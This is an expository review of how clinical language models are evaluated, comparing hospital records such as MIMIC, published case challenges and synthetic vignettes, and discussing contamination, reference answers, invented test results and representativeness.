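# Real versus synthetic patient cases for stress-testing clinical language models

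## What patient cases are and how they are used to test language models

A clinical language model is one used for medical work, such as suggesting diagnoses to a doctor or telling a worried person how soon to seek care. Researchers test it with patient cases, each of which describes one patient's situation. They compare the model's response to each case with a reference answer, which is the diagnosis or recommendation they consider correct. Cases can be taken from hospital files or medical journals, invented by clinicians, or generated by another program. The choice of source is disputed because a model can look safe on one set of cases and dangerous on another.

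### Training data, cutoffs and contamination

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of text, called the pretraining data, including web pages, books and journal articles. They then train it further to follow instructions. The pretraining data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives a cutoff of October 2023 for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

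That date matters when a model is tested on published material. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had printed between 2021 and September 2024. Most were older than the cutoff, so the model may have trained on the puzzles and their printed solutions. Contamination means that test cases or their answers are in a model's training data. Contamination alone does not show that a score is inflated. The model must also have memorized the text, meaning that it can reproduce the case or answer from its training. Developers seldom publish a full list of what they trained on, so outsiders usually have to infer both contamination and memorization.

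The owners of held-out cases keep them unpublished so that no model can train on them. Brodeur and colleagues also used six of these, drawn from an older study of computer diagnosis. Because the cases are secret, outsiders cannot check their quality. Recent cases protect less well against models having seen the answers, since a model with web search can look up an article published after its training cutoff.

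### The kinds of case

A hospital record consists of the notes, results and codes that staff write during a real patient's care, usually without the identifying details. Turning one into a test item takes a lot of work. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* reports that the builders of one such test spent many months parsing and filtering MIMIC, a database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each patient, they kept the history the doctor recorded on admission, the physical examination, the laboratory results and the radiologists' reports.

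Published case reports are journal articles about real patients, written by people who know how the illness turned out. Some journals also present real cases as puzzles, called case challenges. The best known are the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, in which an expert reasons through the findings before the article gives the diagnosis.

An authored vignette is a short case that a clinician writes for testing or teaching, and a generated case is one that a program or language model produces. Both are synthetic, because neither describes a real patient. An altered case is a real or synthetic case in which researchers have changed chosen details or wording. When the test is a conversation, researchers need a simulated patient, which is an actor or language model that plays the patient and answers questions. Medical schools have long hired actors for this,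 and *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lebai Lutfi, 2026) reviews language models as a cheaper substitute.

### One patient in four forms

An invented patient, a 23-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, is in the early stage of diabetic ketoacidosis. Her body lacks insulin and is burning fat instead of sugar, which releases acids that are building up in her blood. She is very thirsty, urinates often and feels sick, though she can keep down sips of water. Her blood pH (7.3) and bicarbonate (18) are a little low, and her glucose (320 milligrams per decilitre) is high. She does not look very ill, but she needs an emergency department now because ketoacidosis can worsen within hours. Her symptoms and values come from a vignette about a male patient in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy,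 Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a test of OpenAI's health tool for consumers.

In the emergency department's notes, her information is spread across many entries. The triage nurse types something like "23F T1DM, nausea, polyuria, tol sips". A doctor pastes in last year's medication list. An hour later, the laboratory returns forty values, of which three or four matter. Perhaps nobody has written down when she last took insulin. Later entries include the order for an insulin drip and the discharge diagnosis. Whoever makes a test case from this record has to cut it off before the treatment reveals the answer.

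Her case would probably never become a journal case report. Early ketoacidosis in a known diabetic is ordinary, and journals prefer unusual cases, though an editor might accept hers if a new drug had triggered it. The physician writing the report would already know the outcome, and would select the informative findings, put them in order and leave out the three dozen normal results. The report would publish the diagnosis and describe what happened to her afterwards, which the notes from the first hours don't cover.

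Her case is tidier still when it is written as a vignette. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each of their 30 scenarios twice, once with symptoms and history only and once with measurements added. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same vignettes through other models. They point out that the text is in the first person, under headings such as "About me", but gives details more precisely than patients do: exact durations, a count of inhaler uses and, in half the cases, vital signs and laboratory values with their reference ranges. In their view, whoever writes such a prompt has already done the thinking that triage requires.

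Her own message might read: "so thirsty since yesterday and up peeing all night, feel a bit sick, think I've got that bug that's going round, should I be worried?" It leaves out her pH and bicarbonate, which she cannot measure at home, and her diabetes, which she did not think to mention. It also adds a wrong guess that she has a bug. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) lists other typical features of this kind of text, including vague times ("since last week") and vague objects ("the small white pill").

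Ramaswamy and colleagues think clean vignettes are a lenient test, because real people leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients also misdescribe what they feel, and that a chatbot can ask patients questions, which a fixed text doesn't allow. If they are right, nobody can tell in advance whether tidying a case raises or lowers the score.

The label "ketoacidosis" can hide large differences between test patients. In the case from Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient, meaning it advised less urgent care than he needed, in 5 of 16 responses when the vignette included laboratory values and in none of 16 when it gave only symptoms. One of the wrong answers called his normal potassium and creatinine reassuring. Across the whole test, though, including measurements raised accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had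 language models write another ketoacidosis case under a physician's direction. This patient was much sicker and had gone three days without insulin, with vomiting, rapid breathing and fruity breath. Five models recognized the emergency every time, but ChatGPT Health was not among them, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

### What "real" and "synthetic" cover

The labels "real" and "synthetic" combine several properties that can vary separately: where the facts came from, who wrote the text, whether the text was public, and where the reference answer came from. Brodeur and colleagues used five management vignettes that test writers had written using facts from real cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.6 used facts from vignettes to write a new message for every trial, in the voice of the patient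 or someone close to them. The median message was 564 words, which seems long for someone in a crisis.

| Test cases | Source of the facts | Writer of the words | Public? | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC cases in *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* | Real patients | Hospital staff, with filtering by researchers | Yes, as a shared benchmark | Diagnosis in the record |
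| Journal conferences in Brodeur and colleagues | Real patients | Physicians writing for a journal | Yes | Diagnosis printed with the case |
| Vignettes in Ramaswamy and colleagues | Invention | Clinicians | Yes, since publication | Three physicians applying guidelines |
| Messages in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* | Vignettes | A language model | New text for each trial | Urgency level set in advance |

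Contamination, where a model has seen the test cases in training, depends on whether the cases are public (the "public" column), and synthetic cases can become public too. The vignettes of Ramaswamy and colleagues were new when the team ran its test in January 2026. The team then put them in an open archive, where developers of later models can collect them for training.

Reference answers differ just as much. A diagnosis in a hospital record rests on what doctors found as the illness ran its course, whereas the right urgency for an invented patient is a judgement. The three physicians who set it for Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues later asked another physician about 15 model responses on which opinions had already diverged,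 and that physician's own choice fell within the accepted range for only 6. With generated cases, the urgency can be set before the case is written. Apartsin and Aperstein describe a process in which the designer fixes the urgency and the model writes a message to match, so the label's accuracy depends on how well the message fits it.

### Estimating a rate and looking for failures

People test models on cases for two different purposes. One is to estimate how often a model will be right in use. Suppose its future patients fall into groups, where group *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of them and the model is right for a fraction *a*ᵢ of that group. Its accuracy in use is then

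*A* = *p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*a*ₙ

A model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of test cases as well as on its answers. On cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right in 35.2 percent of responses when the patient could stay at home, 93.0 percent when a visit within weeks was enough, 76.9 percent when the patient needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 48.4 percent in emergencies. Its overall accuracy on the test's mix of cases was 66 percent. Two hypothetical mixes show how much this figure could change with the same answers. It would be 55 percent if the four groups made up 60, 25, 13 and 2 percent of users, and 79 percent if they made up 10, 50, 35 and 5 percent. Representative sampling gets the shares right without guesswork by drawing cases in the proportions in which they occur in actual use.

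The other purpose is to find out where a model fails. A stress test does this with hard, rare or altered cases, because a sample with natural proportions would be mostly routine cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran every vignette in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, such remarks raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Because the rest of the case stayed the same, the researchers could attribute the difference to the remark. They could not have done this with an ordinary sample of patients, because patients with reassuring friends differ from other patients in many other ways.

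Readers can mistake the result of a stress test for the rate at which a model fails in real use. The best-known number from this study is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies. That number comes from four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma and ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary run, the same researchers tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate to 17 percent. Neither figure measures how often the tool misses emergencies among its users, because that depends on which emergencies they bring to it. The asthma failures are still a real finding, and a developer can act on them without knowing how common such patients are.

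Real cases are not always representative, and they can be used for stress tests just as synthetic cases can. The MIMIC test used real patients but was not representative even of people with abdominal pain, because its builders included only patients with one of four diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. They also used those records for a stress test, in which they changed the order of the information and withheld parts of it. The diagnostic accuracy of the models they tried, versions of Llama 2 from 2023, shifted markedly.

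### From 1959 to the recent counts

Testing diagnostic machines on cases is much older than language models. Brodeur and colleagues trace it to a 1959 article in *Science*, in which Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued for cases as the standard of evaluation. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a commentary from 1999, ranks that article as the most important of its kind before 1960. The *New England Journal*'s conferences became the usual benchmark, first for programs that calculated probabilities, then for rule-based systems and online symptom checkers. But Ledley and Lusted had written in a companion paper of November 1959, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, that much work remained "in trying these methods under practical conditions".

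Sixty-five years later, little of that work had been applied to language models. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that *JAMA* first released online in 2024, categorized 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5 percent used real patient data. The rest relied on material such as examination questions and clinicians' vignettes.

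A newer review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found a higher share. Of 4,609 peer-reviewed studies up to September 2025, 1,048 (23 percent) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Some of the rise may come from the method, since the two reviews searched differently and sorted studies into different categories. But reviews of single specialties found similar shares, with 45 of 187 studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* and about a third of 31 in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*. "Real patient data" is also a wider category than patient cases, and in the ophthalmology review it includes images of the eye. Another 48 of the ophthalmology studies gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell where their data had come from.

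## The case for testing on hospital records

People who want models tested on hospital records argue that a model working in a hospital will have to read notes that leave things out, contradict each other and arrive in no helpful order. Vignettes and case challenges don't require this. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, grant that exams and case challenges test medical knowledge, but argue that only real patient data, used under realistic conditions, can show how well a model would make clinical decisions. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, make the milder argument that benchmark scores may overstate the models' ability because clinicians cleaned up the cases in many benchmarks, including several that the team itself used.

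The argument for testing on hospital records holds as long as a model's score on tidy cases does not predict its score on real notes, even if models do no worse on real notes.

### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in *Science* in April 2026. They randomly selected patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

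In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues describe taking text straight from each record at three points in the visit. The triage text included the nurse's note, the main complaint, the first vital signs and how the patient had arrived. The text from the end of the emergency visit contained the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, along with laboratory and imaging reports. The third set was the admitting team's notes.

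Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two attending physicians (fully trained specialists) in internal medicine each used this text to list up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians had already read every patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They scored the lists from 0 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant that a list contained the right diagnosis or something very close. Software first reduced every list to plain disease names so that its style would not reveal whether a person or a model had written it. When asked which it was, one rater answered "can't tell" 84 percent of the time and the other 94 percent.

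The table gives the share of patients for whom each list scored 4 or 5, with the number of patients that the percentage implies.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model's lead was statistically significant at the first two points. At admission, the model was ahead of the better physician by two patients. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). Even allenlimd, a critic of the study's other experiments, calls this one "well-engineered" in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model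 AI Clinical Benchmarks*.

It is good evidence, but for a narrower claim than Rodman's. Besides raw findings, the triage text had a field for a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes gave the treating doctors' diagnoses and plans. Some of the rise from 67 to 82 percent may come from reading those opinions. A second opinion normally starts from the first doctor's notes, so the setting is realistic, but the triage figures are the better measure of what o1 could work out on its own. The scoring was also fairly noisy, as the two raters gave the same score to only 54 percent of the lists before discussing them.

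In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objects that the doctors and models wrote second-opinion lists, which is "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Brodeur and colleagues largely agree, calling the experiment a proof of concept and noting that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

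The hospital had never published these notes, so the team did not have to worry that o1-preview had seen them in training. For the journal cases, the team checked for this by comparing the model's scores on cases from before and after its knowledge cutoff. However, because the hospital records are private, outsiders cannot rerun the experiment.

### Models that have to ask for tests

Two years earlier, Hager and colleagues had tested whether a model can decide what information to gather, which the emergency experiment did not test. Their MIMIC test, described above, covered 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. The model first read the history of the patient's illness. It then had to request a physical examination, a specific laboratory test or a scan, and a program returned the result from the patient's record. The model kept making requests until it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

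Three chat models built on Meta's Llama 2 correctly diagnosed between 58.8 and 67.8 percent of patients when given all the relevant results at once, and between 45.5 and 54.9 percent when they had to request them. Given all the results for a subset of 80 patients, German doctors in training averaged 87.5 percent and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5 percent. Requiring the models to request results exposed failures that a complete case would have hidden. One model requested pancreatic enzymes, a standard test for pancreatitis, for only 56.5 percent of patients with the disease. The models also tried to use tools that did not exist, about once in every two to five patients.

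Newer models do far better. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, repeated the version of the test that supplies all the information. The five models they tested scored between 82.0 and 90.4 percent, and the lowest-scoring model had one thirty-fifth as many parameters as the Llama 2 models. They also built a larger test, with 10,000 patients and 19 diseases, in which the model must request specific items by name, such as an abdominal examination or a troponin level. On that test, the small model scored only 51.3 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 percent. The larger test is easier in one respect, because the models receive a list of the 19 possible diagnoses.

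*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 546 admissions from the same database, covering twelve diseases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, requesting its own tests, diagnosed an average of 91.7 percent correctly. The paper's figures work out to about 96 percent for the 383 patients with one of Hager's four diseases and 82 percent for the rest. Among the larger groups, accuracy was lowest for pneumonia, at 53.3 percent of 21 patients. By comparison, four physicians in an earlier study correctly diagnosed 77.6 percent of 290 admissions from an overlapping set. That study tested MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

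The patient selections differ, so the scores are not exactly comparable with those from 2024. Even so, Hager's conclusion about Llama 2 clearly does not apply to current models, and cases of the four abdominal diseases no longer distinguish good models from very good ones.

### How much of the mess survives

The argument for testing on hospital records is that they are incomplete and contradictory, but researchers remove much of this disorder when they turn records into test items. Hager and colleagues excluded patients who had no recorded physical examination, no laboratory tests or no abdominal imaging, as well as anyone with two of the four diseases they studied. Where the hospital had repeated a laboratory test, they kept only the first result. Each step is reasonable, but together they weaken the case for using real patients.

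MIMIC's histories are also tidier than bedside notes because they come from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that doctors choose what to include in these summaries in hindsight and may omit distracting observations, rival explanations and doubts. The researchers compared the main complaint in the summary with the one entered at triage for 137,035 admissions, and the two matched word for word in 11 percent. Much of the difference comes from abbreviations and added detail, but it still shows that doctors retell the patient's arrival in the summary, as they do in a published case report.

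Using unedited records also causes problems because they can reveal the answer. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, searched the histories of 367 MIMIC patients with abdominal pain and found the name of a candidate diagnosis in 79. When they deleted these names, their model's error rate on the history alone rose only from 28.3 to 29.7 percent. Hager and colleagues removed patients whose history named the disease and cut the radiologists' conclusions from the scan reports.

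The best reply to this objection is the emergency experiment, which used notes written during the visit and cut them off at fixed points. The objection therefore applies more to discharge summaries than to records in general.

### Tests that nobody ordered

A record holds results only for tests that somebody ordered. If a model asks for a different one, the program has nothing to return, whether the request was sensible or useless. Hager's 2,400 patients had 1,836 abdominal CT reports between them, so at least 564 patients had none, and a model that asked for a CT scan of one of them got a refusal.

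Wu and Rus took 1,834 emergency visits from MIMIC and had a small model, which they had trained for the task, request all twelve available groups of tests, one at a time. At each step, between 62 and 79 percent of the requests had no recorded result. The model's error rate was 28.3 percent with the history alone, 27.5 percent after one request and 34.3 percent after all twelve.

That rise does not mean that testing harms diagnosis. A stronger model might have ignored the empty answers, and nobody would order all twelve groups for every patient with a sore abdomen. The researchers also took most results from discharge notes, so a test that the hospital ran but nobody mentioned would count as missing. The figures do show that a model's score on records depends partly on how well it handles gaps left by other people's decisions. Those gaps can even help the model, because doctors usually order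 a lipase test when they suspect the pancreas, so the presence of any result is a hint.

Hager and colleagues offer two replies. First, MIMIC contains everything gathered during the stay, so it must contain whatever the diagnosis needed. Second, real hospitals have broken scanners and unavailable tests, so a useful model should manage when a test is missing. The second reply is sound up to a point, though real scanners are rarely unavailable for two requests in three. The first holds only if the treating doctors reached the right diagnosis by the only reasonable route. A model that would have reached it with a cheaper or safer test gets no credit for doing so.

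Schwethelm and colleagues reduce the number of failed requests by choosing patients whose records hold the decisive evidence. For example, they require an electrocardiogram where the diagnosis is a heart attack. But this filter also discards patients whose doctors never ordered the decisive test, including some for whom a second opinion would have mattered most.

### Whose diagnosis counts as correct

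Most tests on MIMIC use the recorded diagnosis as the reference answer, but the treating doctor may have been wrong. If 5 percent of the recorded diagnoses were mistaken, a model that was always right would score 95 percent, while one that matched every recorded diagnosis, mistakes included, would score 100. This problem matters a good deal when models score 96 percent, though it mattered little when they scored 50.

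A recorded diagnosis can also be true and still be a poor answer key. Bao and colleagues built a diagnostic program and examined the four cases in which it was confident but wrong. In one, a CT scan from the day after gallbladder surgery showed bleeding in the abdomen, and the program gave the bleeding as its diagnosis. The reference answer was the inflamed gallbladder that had led to the operation. Of the program's 144 wrong answers on gallbladder inflammation, 103 named gallstones but not the inflammation. Some of those may be real failures, since inflammation changes the treatment, but the score cannot separate them from differences in how people code a disease.

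One remedy is to have clinicians review the cases. Brodeur and colleagues did so, and their two reviewers could use follow-up visits to correct the first impression. In *HeartAgent* (2026), a study of a diagnostic system for heart disease, three experts went beyond the recorded diagnosis by reviewing each case and writing down the three most likely diagnoses with their reasons. Such review is slow, feasible for 76 patients but hard to imagine for 10,000. Another remedy is to choose diseases whose treatment can confirm the diagnosis. Of Hager's 957 patients with appendicitis, 808 had the appendix removed, which let a surgeon see whether the diagnosis was right. Both remedies still miss diseases that nobody looked for, either at the time or later.

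### One hospital in Boston

Hager, Schwethelm, Bao, Wu and Brodeur all used patient records from Beth Israel, the hospital whose data make up MIMIC. MIMIC is popular because researchers elsewhere can get access to it, under rules that few hospitals have matched. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that their data are in English and reflect American guidelines, and that nobody knows how well the results apply to other countries. Their patients also came to the hospital between 2008 and 2019, before COVID-19 and several years of new drugs.

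Some teams have added records from a second hospital. *HeartAgent* uses records from the University of Minnesota as well as MIMIC. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) adds patients with liver cancer from West China Hospital in Sichuan. Bao and colleagues checked their program on records from Stanford, where it ranked patients by risk of death about as well as it had in Boston. This result is encouraging, but it concerns prognosis, since the Stanford data had no clinical notes or presenting history from which to make a diagnosis. The Minnesota and Sichuan records are private, so other researchers usually cannot check results from a second hospital.

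### How many patients a rare danger takes

If a dangerous condition turns up once in 2,000 emergency visits, 20,000 consecutive patients would include ten cases on average, but the chance of getting at least ten would be only 54 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 31,400 patients. A random sample of 76 visits would have a 4 percent chance of including any cases. Even a model that recognized ten out of ten cases could, at the usual 95 percent confidence, still be missing as many as a quarter of such patients.

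Supporters of records can answer that testers don't have to take patients in order. MIMIC's emergency data cover more than 200,000 visits, according to *MTDiag* (2026), which builds diagnostic conversations from them, so a search should find about 100 patients with the condition. Testers can stress-test the model by measuring its accuracy on those 100, then weight that accuracy by how often the condition occurs to estimate a rate from the same records.

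The number of usable cases falls quickly once researchers also require a complete record. The 546 admissions in Bao's test include nine patients with meningitis and seven with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 40 percent on those seven, which would be alarming if typical but could easily be due to chance.

A search by diagnosis also finds only the patients whose doctors made that diagnosis. If the hospital sent someone home with an unrecognized tear in the aorta, the database would list them under "chest pain". To find that patient, someone would have to read the records of later visits, as Brodeur's reviewers did for 76 patients, but here they would have to do so for tens of thousands.

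## The case for testing on published case reports and case challenges

A hospital database may hold only a handful of usable patients with a given rare disease, whereas medical journals have described such patients for generations. Published cases also involve real patients and hard problems, and their diagnoses are usually better established than those taken from discharge codes. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences as lightly edited transcripts of meetings at Massachusetts General Hospital. Most are diagnostic puzzles that end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology, the laboratory examination of patient samples.

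Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* that exam questions, the usual alternative, have become too easy for current models. They wrote more than 2,000 questions from journal cases, keeping each patient's full information and test results. Human experts still had an advantage within their own specialties, while the models did better across a wide range of specialties.

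Researchers have long used the conferences as a benchmark, so results can also be compared over time. *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) cites two early studies in which GPT-4's first guess was right for 39 percent of 70 conference cases and 42 percent of 75. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 was right on 78.6 percent of 304 cases, although it started with a few sentences and had to ask for everything else. The cases and scoring rules differed, so these figures are better evidence that models improved than of how much they improved.

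Anyone can download the open-access reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles, and rerun a test built on them. Models may also have trained on these reports because they are freely available. The conferences, however, are behind the journal's paywall. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, 2025) keep their full test on the conferences private but plan to release 100 cases with the journal's permission.

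### From article to test item

A conference article is easy to turn into a test because it already separates the case presentation from the expert's discussion. In the simplest test, researchers show a model the case presentation and check whether its list of diagnoses includes the published diagnosis.

Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench from all 7,102 conferences published between October 1923 and February 2025. The benchmark has 47,648 questions in ten tasks, which include listing possible diagnoses, planning the next tests, finding the right citation for a clinical claim and reading medical images. But the tasks that ask for a diagnosis use at most 377 cases, all from 2015 or later. In one task, the model reads the patient's history in stages. After the first stage, o3's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 27 percent of cases, and that share rose by 28 percentage points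 by the fifth stage.

Ordinary case reports have no break before the diagnosis, so test builders often have a language model make one. For CUPCase, Perets and colleagues took 3,562 reports from the *Journal of Medical Case Reports* and told GPT-4o-mini to delete the diagnosis and everything that happened after it. When they read 35 of the resulting cases, five still named the disease. They ran the model again, this time telling it which diagnosis to remove, and found no remaining diagnoses in a new sample of 35. With a sample of that size, the diagnosis could still remain in up to about 8 percent of cases, or nearly 300, at 95 percent confidence.

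The model can also extract the wrong answer. One CUPCase patient was a Thai woman with lupus whose urine repeatedly contained the parasite Balantidium. The published article has "urinary balantidiasis" in its title, but the reference answer was suspected lupus with kidney disease. GPT-4o answered balantidiasis, which didn't match the reference answer.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, relied more heavily on a language model to build their test, MedR-Bench. GPT-4o rewrote 1,453 open-access reports as structured cases, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment. It also summarized the reasoning in each report's discussion section so the researchers could score a model's steps as well as its answer. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 89.8 percent of patients correctly when given all the findings, and 71.8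 percent when it had to choose the tests itself in a single round.

The treatment answers in such tests are less reliable than the diagnoses. The reference answer is whatever treatment the reporting doctors gave, and doctors seldom write up their failures. *The clinical case report*, a review of the genre, cites a count in which only 5 percent of *Lancet* case reports described treatment that failed. No model in MedR-Bench got more than 31 percent of treatment plans right, but some of the plans marked wrong may have been reasonable alternatives.

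Other test builders also alter the patients in the reports, so the resulting patients resemble real ones but never existed. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,500 recent and little-cited reports. GPT-5.2 turned each one into a question about the step that had made it worth publishing, and Claude Opus 4 then changed details such as the patient's age or added an unrelated illness. Physicians rated the results for realism, and 639 questions remained after these ratings and earlier filtering.

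### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft designed a test in which the model has to decide what information to seek. They took 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal* between 2017 and 2025 and shortened each opening to two or three sentences. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antibiotics have not helped. The model or doctor being tested can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

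A second language model called the gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the requests. It is given the whole article, including the diagnosis, and rules that physicians devised. It gives a finding only when the solver asks for it, refuses vague requests such as "blood work", and does not interpret results.

A third model, the judge, scores how closely the solver's diagnosis matches the printed one on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge on five. In four of those, they thought the judge was too strict.

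Each test also has a price, so that a solver can't do well just by ordering everything. Each round of questions counts as a doctor's visit and costs $300. Software matches each test to a billing code and finds its price in a large American health system's 2023 price list. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. It then confirmed the diagnosis with a test for toxic alcohols, at a total cost of $795.

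Over all the cases, o3 alone was right on 78.6 percent at an average cost of $7,850 per case, while one version of MAI-DxO, also running on o3, was right on 79.9 percent at about $2,400. Twenty-one general physicians worked on the 56 newest cases and averaged 19.9 percent. MAI-DxO did about as well on those cases as on the rest. The physicians were not allowed to look anything up, because a search might have led them to the published article.

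*Science* published the study in October 2026 with updated figures. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system scored 83 percent, while general physicians scored 22 percent unaided and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches.

### Test results that nobody measured

In early trials, doctors and models often asked for information that was not in the article. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that solvers could infer from this reply that they had departed from what the real doctors had done, and that it discouraged sound alternative reasoning. Missing results in hospital records have the same drawback. The team therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result, consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

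If a solver orders a thyroid test for the woman with the sore throat and the article doesn't report one, the gatekeeper makes up her hormone levels. The patient and her diagnosis are real, but part of her laboratory record is now synthetic, and that part grows each time a solver orders another test the article doesn't report.

A panel of physicians read 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that the solver had not ordered, interpretations, and decisive results that came too early. They flagged eight replies, or 1.6 percent, and agreed after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is good evidence that single replies rarely give the answer away. But the panel couldn't check whether the invented values matched what the patient's tests would have shown, because nobody ran those tests.

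Hospital records allow a stricter check, because researchers can compare invented results with real ones. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had open-weight models act as gatekeepers for emergency patients in MIMIC. They used classifiers trained on real laboratory results to predict each diagnosis from the invented ones. Telling a gatekeeper the diagnosis barely changed how much its results revealed about it. The invented results carried only 16 to 62 percent of the diagnostic signal in the real ones, depending on the gatekeeper and the classifier.

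The invented results were also too typical. When a patient's real result was normal but the disease usually makes it abnormal, one gatekeeper with the full file reported the expected abnormality 61 percent of the time. Among 175 patients with diseases that doctors usually diagnose from blood and urine tests, a model was 8 percentage points more likely to list the right diagnosis in its top five with that gatekeeper's results than with the real ones.

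That last finding is tentative because the researchers chose this small group after their main test was inconclusive. Their gatekeepers also invented every laboratory result, whereas Microsoft's can take the decisive ones from the article. Still, a physician reading replies one at a time would probably not notice that a patient's results were all a little too close to the textbook.

Some benchmarks leave gaps in the case report unfilled. In *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the answering model may return only what the report documents, and 25 to 35 percent of turns produced no finding. A refusal can't give away the diagnosis, because the solver already has it and must reconstruct how the doctors reached it. MedR-Bench also returns a refusal when the report has no result, but its solvers don't know the diagnosis, and they often kept asking for tests that they already had or could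 not get.

### What editors choose to print

Journals do not publish a representative sample of patients. *The reporting requirements of case reports*, an analysis of journals' instructions to authors, found 21 journals that discussed what makes a report worth publishing. The reasons included rarity, unusual features, unexpected outcomes and new methods of diagnosis or treatment. Rarity alone may not be enough, since *Writing case reports for ecancer* warns that most editors would be reluctant to take "only the 46th such reported case in the world" unless it had a clear message.

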